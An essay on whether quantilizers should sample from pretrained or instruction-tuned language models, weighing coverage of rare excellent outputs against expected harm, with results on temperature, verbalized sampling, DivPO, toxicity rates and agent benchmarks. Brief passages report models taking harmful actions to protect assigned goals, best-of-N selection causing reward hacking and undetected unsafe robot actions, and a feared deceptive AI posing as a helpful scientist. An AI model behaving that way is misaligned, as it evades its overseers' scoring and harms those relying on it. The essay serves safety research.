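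In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Heavily tuned models in a large-scale search can therefore still produce some outputs that are both excellent and extremely rare.

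We can't tell from the proof whether tuning raised or lowered the probability of finding it. The pretrained model might have needed a tenth as many attempts, or a million times as many. The second seems more likely for a long proof, since pretrained models are poor at staying on a task, but that is a guess. If the models build on earlier attempts, the samples also aren't independent, so the formula for pass@k doesn't apply. Settling the question would require running the same search with the pretrained version of the same model, on problems easy enough for both to solve sometimes.

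## Attempts to recover the lost outputs

Instruction tuning can make an answer unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it. A new prompt or sampling setting might then bring the answer back, and an operator could keep the tuned model. If tuning has damaged the ability, the operator needs to train the model further or use the pretrained model. Recovery experiments have found both situations. Prompts alone bring back many ordinary answers that tuned models rarely give by default, so the models can still produce much of the variety that seemed lost. Prompts recover less variety in story writing, and almost no experiment measures how often rare, excellent answers return.

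### Temperature

Sampling at a temperature T above 1 raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Because this happens at every step, it encourages unusual choices throughout a long answer, including the many places where they are mistakes as well as the few where they help.

Suppose a 500-token story becomes excellent if it takes an unusual turn at one particular token, which happens in 1 in 1,000 samples. Each of the other 499 tokens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mistake that ruins the story.

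| | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the unusual turn | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Chance of no ruinous mistake | 95% | 66% | 0.7% |
| Chance of an excellent story | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 4,700 |

A modest increase in temperature more than triples coverage in this example, while a large one cuts it by over three quarters. Temperature also can't change how tokens rank by probability. If tuning has pushed the unusual token from second place to fiftieth, the 49 tokens ahead of it remain more likely at any temperature.

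Padmakumar and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their combined novelty score when they varied the temperature of the pretrained OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2. Originality kept rising with temperature, but the score eventually dropped as quality worsened. The best temperature differed between tasks.

Results for tuned models are less encouraging. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) reports that answers to open-ended prompts stay alike even at high temperatures. It attributes this partly to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Llama 3.1 8B assistant, when asked to invent people, named more than 10% of them Astrid. Changing the temperature didn't solve this, because quality fell sharply. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani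 and colleagues, 2026) reports that above a certain temperature, stories from fine-tuned models got worse without becoming more varied.

None of these tests held quality constant, and none counted excellent answers. A quantilizer discards the ruined answers, so it can tolerate a lower average. A small increase in temperature might therefore help it, as in the example, even where the typical answer gets worse.

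### Asking for something different

In NoveltyBench, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried three ways of getting more varied answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro: paraphrasing the prompt for each sample, giving the model a standing instruction to be "a producer of unique answers", and in-context regeneration, which keeps the model's earlier answers in the conversation and asks for a different one. The first two barely helped. Only in-context regeneration brought the models roughly level with the eight human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini passed the humans on the utility score.

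This is good evidence that the alternatives were hidden. The prompts only listed answers to avoid, so the models must already have been able to produce the others. But with eight answers per prompt, the study recovered answers like a second or third plausible name for a horse, and didn't test for exceptional ones.

Padmakumar and colleagues reported scores for the best outputs. They gave OLMo-7B-Instruct a prompt that asked for rare, high-quality answers. They also tried denial prompting, in which GPT-4o lists the main concepts in an answer, such as a character's arc or a literary device, and the next prompt forbids them. Both methods slightly raised average novelty on stories and poetry but lowered it on practical problems. Quality fell on all three tasks, and denial prompting reduced it from 0.852 to 0.738 on stories.

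The top 10% of outputs mostly got worse with the new prompts. Their novelty, measured on runs of four and six words, was lower than with the ordinary prompt in 11 of 12 comparisons. Each prompt got only one answer, so this is again limited evidence about how a quantilizer would perform. But if the new prompts had brought back an appreciable number of rare, excellent outputs, the top scores should have risen.

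### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. A typical prompt is for five answers, and a variant is limited to answers with a probability below 0.10. The reasoning is that a tuned model tends to give the most typical response to any request. That response is one familiar joke when the user requests a joke about coffee, but a varied list when the user requests five jokes with their probabilities.

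In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised embedding distance to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of an ordinary prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling. The tuned model thus retained about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, but showed less than a quarter of it with an ordinary prompt.

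Another test used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". With an ordinary prompt, models kept naming a few states such as California and Texas. Verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers than ordinary prompting, and nearly all its answers were still correct. When Claude 4 Sonnet estimated a probability for each state, its average estimates closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

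Quality held up less well in creative writing. An AI judge scored the basic method's poems about as highly as those from other methods, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge some loss of quality, mainly in smaller models. Asking for reasoning before the list avoided this loss and raised quality in larger models. Human raters compared how different the outputs were but did not rate their quality.

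Asking for a list may increase diversity more than asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave jokes 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the model listed several jokes, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more with poems and stories than with jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had little or no benefit on simple factual questions. With up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 94.1% of the correct answers when it listed as many as it could, and 92.2% when it also gave probabilities. Llama 8B covered 96.5% without probabilities and 97.8% with them. With either prompt, tuned models can still produce nearly all the correct answers to such questions.

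Prompting restores only some of the lost variety in stories. Springer and colleagues asked tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write several stories in one conversation and to vary them. The stories became more varied, but were still less varied than those from the pretrained models.

Having the model plan before it writes is another way to add variety. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes having the model draft a plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then write the answer at the default temperature. This confines most of the randomness to the choice of idea. If the operator in the earlier example could raise the temperature to 2 at the decisive token alone, one story in 34 would be excellent. In practice, the tuned model also writes the plans, so they reflect its usual preferences. Springer and colleagues tested a similar brainstorming step, and it didn't close the gap to the pretrained models either.

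Lowering the probability limit in a verbalized sampling prompt increases variety further, but an answer that the model labels "1%" may not appear once in every 100 samples. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not test whether such prompts retrieve excellent answers that an ordinary prompt produces once in 1,000 samples.

### The safety of a changed distribution

Each of these methods gives the quantilizer a new base distribution D. The bound C/q depends on the expected cost under the distribution the operator samples from, so the operator has to establish safety again for each new prompt or temperature. A model whose ordinary answers are safe may give unsafe ones at a temperature of 1.3, or when a prompt asks for unlikely answers.

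The old estimate of C is still usable only if we know a limit on how much more likely the change makes any answer. If no answer becomes more than k times as likely, the expected harm is at most k · C/q. Raising the temperature can make k very large. In the example above, each ruinous token becomes about 8 times as likely at T = 1.3 and 99 times as likely at T = 2. If a harmful answer needs two such tokens, those two steps multiply its probability by nearly 10,000 at T = 2.

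Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not make models less safe in their tests, though such tests cover only part of C. With in-context regeneration, each answer also depends on the earlier ones, so the operator has to define D for the whole procedure.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

Prompts work only if the tuned model can still follow them. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models could by training them to favor one side of a disagreement and then telling them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

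For each value, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, for 12 training runs in total. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. About half the questions, including all those about work and family, were used only for testing.

They measured which side the model chose by default, whether it followed an instruction to take a given side, and whether it could recognize which answer expressed a side described to it. For instruction following, a question counted as a success only if the model obeyed for both sides. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 on the test questions.

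| | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answer for each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the models almost always chose the trained side, whichever side the prompt requested. Results were nearly the same for work and family, so the models had learned a general preference rather than just answers to particular questions. With DPO, the models followed instructions more than 80% of the time under the weakest training pressure and less than 25% of the time under the strongest.

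A model might give the wrong answer because it can't identify which answer fits the requested side, or it might identify the right answer but give the other one anyway. On most questions where the models failed to follow instructions, they also failed to identify the right answer. On a smaller set, they identified it but didn't choose it.

Dierking and colleagues then gave the collapsed Llama models further SFT on recognition questions alone, which never asked the models to take a side. After a few updates, both recognition and instruction following exceeded 90%, but in ten of the 12 runs the models still chose their trained side by default at least 92% of the time.

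The quick recovery suggests that much of the ability was still in the model. But recognition training also taught the model something new, since both scores ended up higher than before the one-sided training. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of prompt are worded similarly, so practice on one may directly improve performance on the other. They don't claim to have proved that lost recognition causes the failure to follow instructions.

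The paper's own survey experiment complicates the explanation. Llama was trained on political questions where very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Its success at following instructions fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so lost recognition can't have caused the decline. Recognition training helped here too, raising success at following instructions to 66% and recognition to 64%.

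The loss was also much smaller when models answered in their own words. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When Llama had to argue for the side it was trained against, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At one point in training, the models almost never chose the opposing option in multiple-choice questions, but their written answers still leaned toward that side, with a score of 4.89, so the arguments had not disappeared.

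After recognition training, the average score for taking a requested side was 6.63, slightly above the original level. However, 13% of the answers were malformed, and in one run only 21% were valid. The judge rated only which side an answer took, so the experiment shows that a suppressed viewpoint can return, but not whether its best arguments return too. It also suggests that a tuned model used as the utility function U may fail to recognize good answers of a kind that its training disfavoured.

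### Training that favours rare good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference optimization (DivPO) changes which pairs of answers direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from. Ordinary DPO usually prefers the highest-scoring answer in a sample and rejects the lowest-scoring one. DivPO prefers the most unusual of the answers whose reward is close to the highest, and rejects the most common of the low-scoring answers. In one version, the most unusual answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, so the training directly favours answers that are both rare and good.

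The main setting, ρ, determines how far below the best reward an answer can fall and still qualify. At ρ = 0.3, an answer qualifies if its reward is in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B assistant on 10,000 real user prompts and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, using GPT-4 as the judge. The diversity column gives the number of different words across 32 answers to each prompt.

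| | Win rate, adjusted for length | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 23.6% | 1,393 |
| After DPO | 41.3% | 995 |
| After DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 41.7% | 1,327 |
| After DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 42.3% | 1,455 |
| After DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 31.3% | 1,910 |

Up to ρ = 0.4, DivPO matched DPO's quality with much more variety. At ρ = 0.5, where every answer can qualify, quality dropped. When the task was to invent people, another version of DivPO raised the share of different names, cities and jobs from 24% to 54%, with no change in the reward model's average score. All the training answers came from the tuned model, so the model must already have been able to produce them.

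Like RLVR, DivPO can't reinforce answers missing from its samples, and an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries will be missing from a set of 32 samples 97% of the time. Like MARA, it can pass over an excellent answer that the reward model underrates. The results show that variety increased while average quality stayed similar, but they don't include the quality of the best answers.

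*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a change to the KL penalty instead. The penalty combines two terms: cross-entropy, which keeps the model close to the original distribution p₀, and entropy, which rewards spreading probability widely. If entropy has weight a and cross-entropy has weight b, the optimum is

p(a₁) ∝ p₀(a₁)^(b/a) · exp(r(a₁)/a)

for each answer a₁. Equal weights give the usual formula. With b at half of a, an answer that started out 600 times less likely than an equally rewarded rival ends up only about 24 times less likely. This could offset raters' preference for typical text, which pushes the exponent above one. It also makes rare bad answers more common unless the reward model gives them low scores.

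Dierking and colleagues propose a method for controlling how often each viewpoint appears. They prove that the best way to meet such a target is to multiply the probabilities of all answers with the same viewpoint by the same factor. If reward training left a viewpoint in 2% of answers and the target raises it to 50%, an excellent answer with that viewpoint becomes 25 times as likely. But if training made an ingenious answer rarer than a routine one with the same viewpoint, the method leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In a preliminary test, the method moved one value closer to its target while reward training pushed another toward one side.

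Two other methods let the operator choose which kind of answer to sample. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that each stand for a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce several correct solutions on demand. In mathematics and code, this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning, whereas a model that started from standard SFT lost it. The method could help preserve rare solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one survives.

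### Preserving the pretrained model's range

Springer and colleagues compared pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and an AI judge labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The stories' variety increased with model size in the pretrained versions but decreased in the tuned ones. The decline in variety with size in NoveltyBench is therefore probably due to tuning rather than size itself. However, some of the pretrained models' variety may come from poor stories.

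Larger models may lose more variety because they fit the SFT examples more closely. In experiments, models that fitted the examples better wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

Annotation-anchored training addresses this loss by separating what a text is about from how well it is written. During pretraining, short tags describing the topic, setting, characters and other features precede each passage, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags as well as the text that follows them. During supervised fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags, but the model is not trained to predict them. It therefore learns to write better answers for given tags without learning to prefer the narrower range of tags in the examples. When it answers a prompt, it first generates tags and then writes an answer to fit them.

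The table shows the variety of the stories, measured as the average entropy of the judge's labels.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretrained model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The largest model avoided 85% of the loss and performed about as well as its ordinary counterpart on standard benchmarks, including GSM8K (36.4% against 35.4%). Its stories were also more varied at the same judged quality, though not necessarily good. One printed example starts promisingly in Baghdad but then describes a person "whose silhouette seemed to dance with the world only to move apart". The experiment shows that unusual subjects can survive tuning, but testing whether excellent stories about them survive too would require a much stronger model.

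The method can't restore variety to an existing model because it depends on annotated pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during SFT, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Variety also dropped sharply when a fully trained model answered without generating tags first.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) proposes replacing some of an existing tuned model's layers with the original pretrained ones, if the pretrained weights are available. On questions with many correct answers, this made the responses more varied in three model families while keeping most of them correct. Combining the method with verbalized sampling produced additional correct answers that prompting alone had evidently missed.

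### Drafting with a pretrained model

An operator can also use the pretrained model to generate ideas and the tuned model to write them up. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pretrained model's drafts contains an excellent idea, but only one in 50 of those is well written, so one draft in 50,000 is good enough. If the tuned model can turn half of the drafts with the excellent idea into good answers, the pair succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, ten times as often as a tuned model that finds the answer once in 20,000 attempts by itself. The advantage disappears if the tuned model usually replaces the unusual idea with a familiar one. If only one in 50 rewrites succeeded, the pair would produce a good answer once in 50,000 attempts, the same rate as the pretrained model alone.

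Developers have used this approach to build training data. They sample answers from both the pretrained and tuned models, have the tuned model rewrite the pretrained model's answers, and discard answers that are unsafe or follow the prompt poorly. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the more unusual of the answers with similar rewards. In tests on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench by 33% to 134% and largely preserved scores for following instructions. On the same models, DivPO, which uses only the tuned model's answers, reduced the number by 0% to 6%. The contrast suggests that the pretrained model supplied usable answers that the tuned model rarely produced.

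The two models can also work together while generating an answer. Springer and colleagues cite one such method from 2025, which they describe as trading variety against instruction following. The evidence for both approaches concerns distinct answers of acceptable quality. To test directly for rare excellent outputs, researchers would draw thousands of drafts per prompt, have the tuned model rewrite them, and ask expert readers to compare the best results with the best of an equal number of the tuned model's ordinary answers.

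## What the measurements imply for a quantilizer on a tuned model

Whether a quantilizer should sample from a pretrained or a tuned model depends on both coverage (g) and expected harm (C). Tuning usually lowers C, but on some tasks it also lowers g by making rare good outputs rarer. On those tasks, the tuned model offers the better safety guarantee only if C falls by a larger factor than g. On easy tasks, tuning raises g and lowers C, so the tuned model is the better choice. Nobody appears to have measured both g and C for outputs that appear once in thousands of samples.

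### The C/g test

If U ranks the good enough outputs first, an operator who wants every pick to be one of them sets q equal to g. The cost bound C/q then becomes C/g, and the tuned model has the lower bound only if

(pretrained C) / (tuned C) > (pretrained g) / (tuned g).

Suppose each harmful answer counts as one unit of harm, so that C is the probability that a sample is harmful.

| | g | C | Bound C/g | Average draws to a good output |
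|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Tuned model, harm down 100-fold | 1/20,000 | 1/10,000,000 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| Tuned model, harm down 5-fold | 1/20,000 | 1/500,000 | 4% | 20,000 |

Coverage falls twentyfold in both tuned cases, so harm must also fall twentyfold for tuning to break even. The tuned model needs twenty times as many samples either way.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all of a model's harmful answers score well enough to reach the top fraction. Suppose that only a tenth of the pretrained model's harmful answers do, because the rest are crude abuse that no sensible U would rank highly. Suppose also that tuning has removed the crude answers, and that all the remaining harmful ones are plausible enough to reach the top fraction. In the 100-fold case, the pretrained model's actual expected cost is then 0.1% and the tuned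 model's is 0.2%, even though the tuned model's bound is a fifth of the pretrained model's. The most important quantity is how much tuning reduces harm among high-scoring answers, which ordinary safety tests don't measure.

### How far tuning lowers harm

Pretrained models produce harmful text more often than tuned models, which is the most obvious objection to using them. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two pretrained models with their tuned versions.

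| Toxicity rate, pretrained to tuned | Ordinary prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% to 2.6% | 98.8% to 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% to 4.7% | 99.5% to 79.3% |

The rate fell about eightfold and fivefold on ordinary prompts, and less than twofold on toxic ones. The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but some are higher than the maximum scores it reports. They may instead be the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic answer, in which case the rate per answer could have fallen further. Karouzos and colleagues' moderation test found a thirteenfold reduction, which is also less than twentyfold. All these figures concern common, obvious harm from small models, whereas C covers any harm that U misses.

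Tuned models still give harmful answers on rare occasions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five tuned models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the Olmo 3 7B assistant, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

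The probability of harm also depended heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was 5 in a trillion, but a plain rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. That increase is far larger than a factor of twenty, so an operator can't assume that a value of C measured on one prompt holds for another. Angell and colleagues didn't test any pretrained models, so their results don't show how much tuning had reduced these probabilities.

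Changes to pretraining can also lower C. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that such changes cut the rate at which a pretrained model completed harmful prompts from 44% to 11%. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a similar approach cut it from 9.9% to 1.0%. If coverage stayed the same, C/g would fall by the same factors, but these tests did not measure coverage. Tuning does not always help. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning a Mistral model on a general instruction dataset raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of its answers to harmful requests.

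An operator can also make U reject answers that a safety filter flags. This removes much of the harm that tuning removes, which reduces the tuned model's advantage. Suppose 1% of the pretrained model's answers and 0.1% of the tuned model's are obviously harmful, and another 0.001% of each model's are harmful in a way that no filter detects. Without a filter, the tuned model's C is about ten times lower. With a filter that catches all the obvious cases, the two models have the same C, and the one with higher coverage has the better bound.

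### Mixing the two models

An operator who can't tell which model is better could draw some samples from each. Let s be the share of the mixture's good outputs that come from the pretrained model. Then

mixture's C/g = s · (pretrained C/g) + (1 − s) · (tuned C/g).

This is a weighted average, so it lies between the two models' ratios. Mixing the models can limit the harm from choosing the worse one, but the mixture can't have a better ratio than the better model on the same prompt.

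If the operator draws half the samples from each model, the mixture avoids most of the damage from a tuned model with poor coverage but gains almost nothing from a tuned model that is much safer. With the numbers above, the pretrained model supplies 95% of the good outputs, so the mixture's bound stays close to the pretrained model's 1%. It is 0.96% if tuning reduced harm 100-fold and 1.14% if it reduced harm fivefold. Finding a good output takes about 1,900 draws on average. If only one sample in 21 comes from the pretrained model, each model supplies half the good outputs. The bound is then 0.6% with the 100-fold reduction and 2.5% with the fivefold one, and finding a good output takes 10,500 draws on average.

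Over many prompts, a mixture of the pretrained and tuned models can do better than either alone. Suppose C is one in a million on every prompt. On half the prompts, g is 1/1,000 for the pretrained model and 1/100,000 for the tuned model, and on the other half these values are reversed. Each model's bound is then 0.1% on one half and 10% on the other, or about 5% on average. An equal mixture has a bound of about 0.2% on every prompt. An operator who knew which model had the higher g on each prompt could reduce the bound to 0.1% by using that model.

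This result applies to mixtures of whole answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that switches between a pretrained model and its tuned version from token to token, and reports a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality on open-ended writing. Such a system can produce answers that neither model would be likely to write alone, so its coverage and its expected cost can both exceed those of either model. The operator would have to measure both directly on the combined system.

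### Which model the test favours, by task

For most **reasoning** problems with checkable answers, the evidence strongly favours the tuned model, which gives correct answers far more often and is probably no more harmful. On the hardest problems, however, standard RLVR can make some solutions much rarer. If a success rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, harm would have to fall a hundredfold to compensate. But a wrong number that a program rejects does little harm, so C may be tiny for both models, and the compute needed for sampling may determine which model is better. Moderate evidence supports including the pretrained model on the hardest problems, at least when the tuned model has had long training with standard methods.

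Results for **code** are similar if "good" means that a program passes its tests. Hidden harm is a larger concern here because a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole. None of the matched comparisons measured how often that happens. The tuned model is clearly better for routine programs, but the test doesn't show which model is better for rare, ingenious ones.

In creative writing, tuning raises the quality of typical stories and makes them more alike, but no study has measured the coverage of excellent ones. If harm falls eightfold, as Llama's toxicity did on ordinary prompts, the pretrained model has the better bound only if excellent stories become more than eight times rarer after tuning. A human editor who reads the chosen story before publication would catch most of the harm, so coverage matters more. These considerations weakly favor the pretrained model for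 unusual, first-rate work and strongly favor the tuned model for competent work.

On **contested values**, the answer depends on whether the operator wants a view that training disfavoured. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training cut Llama's success at taking either side on request almost a hundredfold in multiple-choice questions. If coverage fell as much, harm would have to fall by the same factor to compensate. But that training was deliberately extreme, and success fell much less in written answers. The evidence is therefore fairly strong against a heavily one-sided model but weak against ordinary assistants. People who disagree about the values may also disagree about which answers count as harmful, and so about C.

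### Plans and actions

Most of this evidence comes from short texts, but a quantilizer might choose plans or actions. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on coverage for actions. It compared 14 pretrained models with their tuned versions on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use, with up to 128 attempts per task. It gave the pretrained models a simple system prompt and parsed their tool calls leniently.

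On WebShop, an online shopping simulation, tuning Gemma 4 31B raised the share of tasks it solved in all 128 attempts from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%. Beyond about three attempts per task, the pretrained model solved more tasks at least once than the tuned one. In the 4-billion-parameter pair, the pretrained model still had not caught up after 128 attempts, so the loss may be worse in larger models. The models' developers don't fully disclose their training, and Oh and colleagues turned off the tuned models' extended reasoning for the main comparison.

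In two other experiments, reinforcement learning increased coverage. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model trained to answer questions that need two dependent searches. Of 100 test questions, the starting model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 81, and SFT on the same training questions lowered it to 73. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of the starting model as the number of attempts grew. They were better at recovering from errors, though their individual actions were often no better than the starting model's.

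Zhai and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, and Zhu and colleagues apparently did too. Their results therefore show what further training does to an assistant, not how an assistant differs from a pretrained model. That can't fully explain the conflict, because Oh and colleagues also started from a tuned model and trained it on FrozenLake, a small navigation game that Zhu and colleagues used too. With PPO, the share of games that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 89% to 74%, so the training details evidently matter.

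None of these three studies measured harm, and harm rates from text may not predict how often a model acts harmfully. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a tuned Qwen model made harmful choices more often when it had to act through a tool call. An agent on a real website also can't make 128 purchases and keep the best one, so a quantilizer has to score each plan before acting, and U has to predict what the plan will do.

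*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection on a simulated robot. At each decision, a tuned model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted their results and scored them for progress and safety. With an accurate simulator, going from 1 proposal to 75 cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With errors in the simulator, the share fell only to 9.1%, and some tasks became more dangerous. In one task, which the researchers chose as a strong example, violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of proposals went from 5 to 50.

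A quantilizer's main risk is harm that its scorer fails to detect. When Khattar and colleagues discarded every proposal that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of undetected unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161 as the number of proposals went from 5 to 75. This was a 1.7-fold increase for fifteen times as many proposals, much slower growth than the worst case allows. When the simulator exaggerated the robot's movements, choosing among proposals at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, reduced violations to 7.2%, from 9.5% when always taking the top one. A quantilizer's random choice is a similar precaution, but the experiment used only one tuned model and no pretrained one.

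How much a quantilizer can raise the probability of a plan with many steps also depends on whether the operator applies it to complete plans or to individual steps. At q = 0.1, choosing a complete plan makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as under D, but choosing each of ten steps separately can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The short-text bound applies to these plans only if D is a distribution over complete plans.

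### Is the extra power worth the cost?

Jermyn's 2022 essay, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that quantilizing adds little to a language model. Sampling from the top fraction q of outputs provides log₂(1/q) bits of optimization and takes about 1/q samples. Moving from q = 1/1,000 to q = 1/20,000 therefore takes 20 times as many samples but raises the optimization only from about 10 bits to about 14. A developer might do better to spend the money on a larger model.

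The essay also argues that safety declines as power grows. A model that imitates human authors will usually imitate ordinary ones, but its best samples may come from imitating someone far more capable, or a deceptive AI that poses as a helpful scientist. The top fraction could then contain a much larger share of dangerous outputs than D as a whole.

The arithmetic is right, but bits are a poor measure of value. If one proof in 1,000 is correct and a program can check it, 10 bits of selection turn almost certain failure into a usable result. The case for a larger model is also compatible with the C/g test. If the larger model raises g from 1/1,000 to 1/10, the operator needs only 10 draws on average, and the bound improves unless C rises a hundredfold or more. Quantilizing is most useful for outputs that are still rare in the best model the operator can get.

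A commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the selected samples to avoid repeating the search each time. This would save computing power, but the second model would only approximate the quantilizer, so the exact bound would no longer hold. Supervised training on highly rated outputs can also narrow the range of what a model produces.

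The concern about dangerous imitations is harder to answer. The concern is that harm concentrates among the highest-scoring samples, where the bound is least pessimistic. Tuning may help by making the model less likely to imitate a careless or malicious author, but nobody has shown that this holds for its one-in-20,000 answers. The twentyfold loss of coverage would also push the quantilizer further into the part of the distribution that the essay warns about.

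### Harms too rare to estimate

Another commenter on Jermyn's essay objected that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. The inequality does hold for harms of any size, as long as C is finite and no cost is negative, but in practice nobody can estimate C. An answer that appears once in a billion samples and does a billion times as much harm as an ordinary bad answer adds one unit to C. In the example above, that would raise the pretrained model's bound from 1% to more than 1,000 units of harm. A million harmless samples would not rule out such an answer, because we could conclude only that harmful answers are probably rarer than about three in a million.

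The bound is still useful for comparison, because C/q is the expected harm of using 1/q ordinary samples without selection. People who would accept 20,000 unfiltered answers from a tuned model to the same prompt should therefore accept one quantilized answer at q = 1/20,000. People use assistants on a huge scale and would probably notice frequent disasters, which gives assistants a track record that pretrained models lack. But a record of everyday chat is weak evidence about requests for things like new laboratory procedures, and it would not include harms that take years to appear.

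If a single catastrophic answer could account for most of C, an operator can't use the test to choose between the models. The operator can limit the damage by quantilizing only over outputs whose effects are contained, such as proofs that a program checks or designs that experts examine before anyone builds them. For an agent with open-ended access to the world, C/g offers little reassurance with either model.

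### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have run a quantilizer, or best-of-N, on matched pretrained and tuned models while measuring both coverage and harm. Carey tested quantilizers on simple control games, and Kirk and colleagues ran best-of-16 on a fine-tuned model and didn't measure harm.

The closest precedent is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), in which 324 people tried to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. One system drew 16 answers from a pretrained model, prompted with example conversations, and kept the two that a preference model rated least harmful. Another was trained by RLHF with the same preference model. The selection system was the hardest to provoke at every size, but this tended to be because it was evasive. Selection can evidently remove harm from a pretrained model's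 answers when the scorer can detect that harm. The experiment doesn't show what happens to harm that the scorer misses, or how often either system gave an excellent answer.

A direct test could use the public Olmo 3 models. Researchers would choose perhaps 100 prompts and set a strict standard for G, such as requiring a proof by an unusual method or a story that expert readers rate among the best. They would draw 20,000 answers per prompt from each model, at temperature 1 and without top-p sampling. With the coverage values in the example, a typical prompt would yield 20 good answers from the pretrained model and one from the tuned model. For tasks without an automatic checker, experts would read the answers that U scored highest and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many good ones U had missed.

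Each model should be given the prompt that works best for it on a separate set of tasks. Oh and colleagues' simple set-up raised pretrained models' average success rate within 32 attempts from 15% to 49% on one benchmark, so a poorly chosen prompt could change the result.

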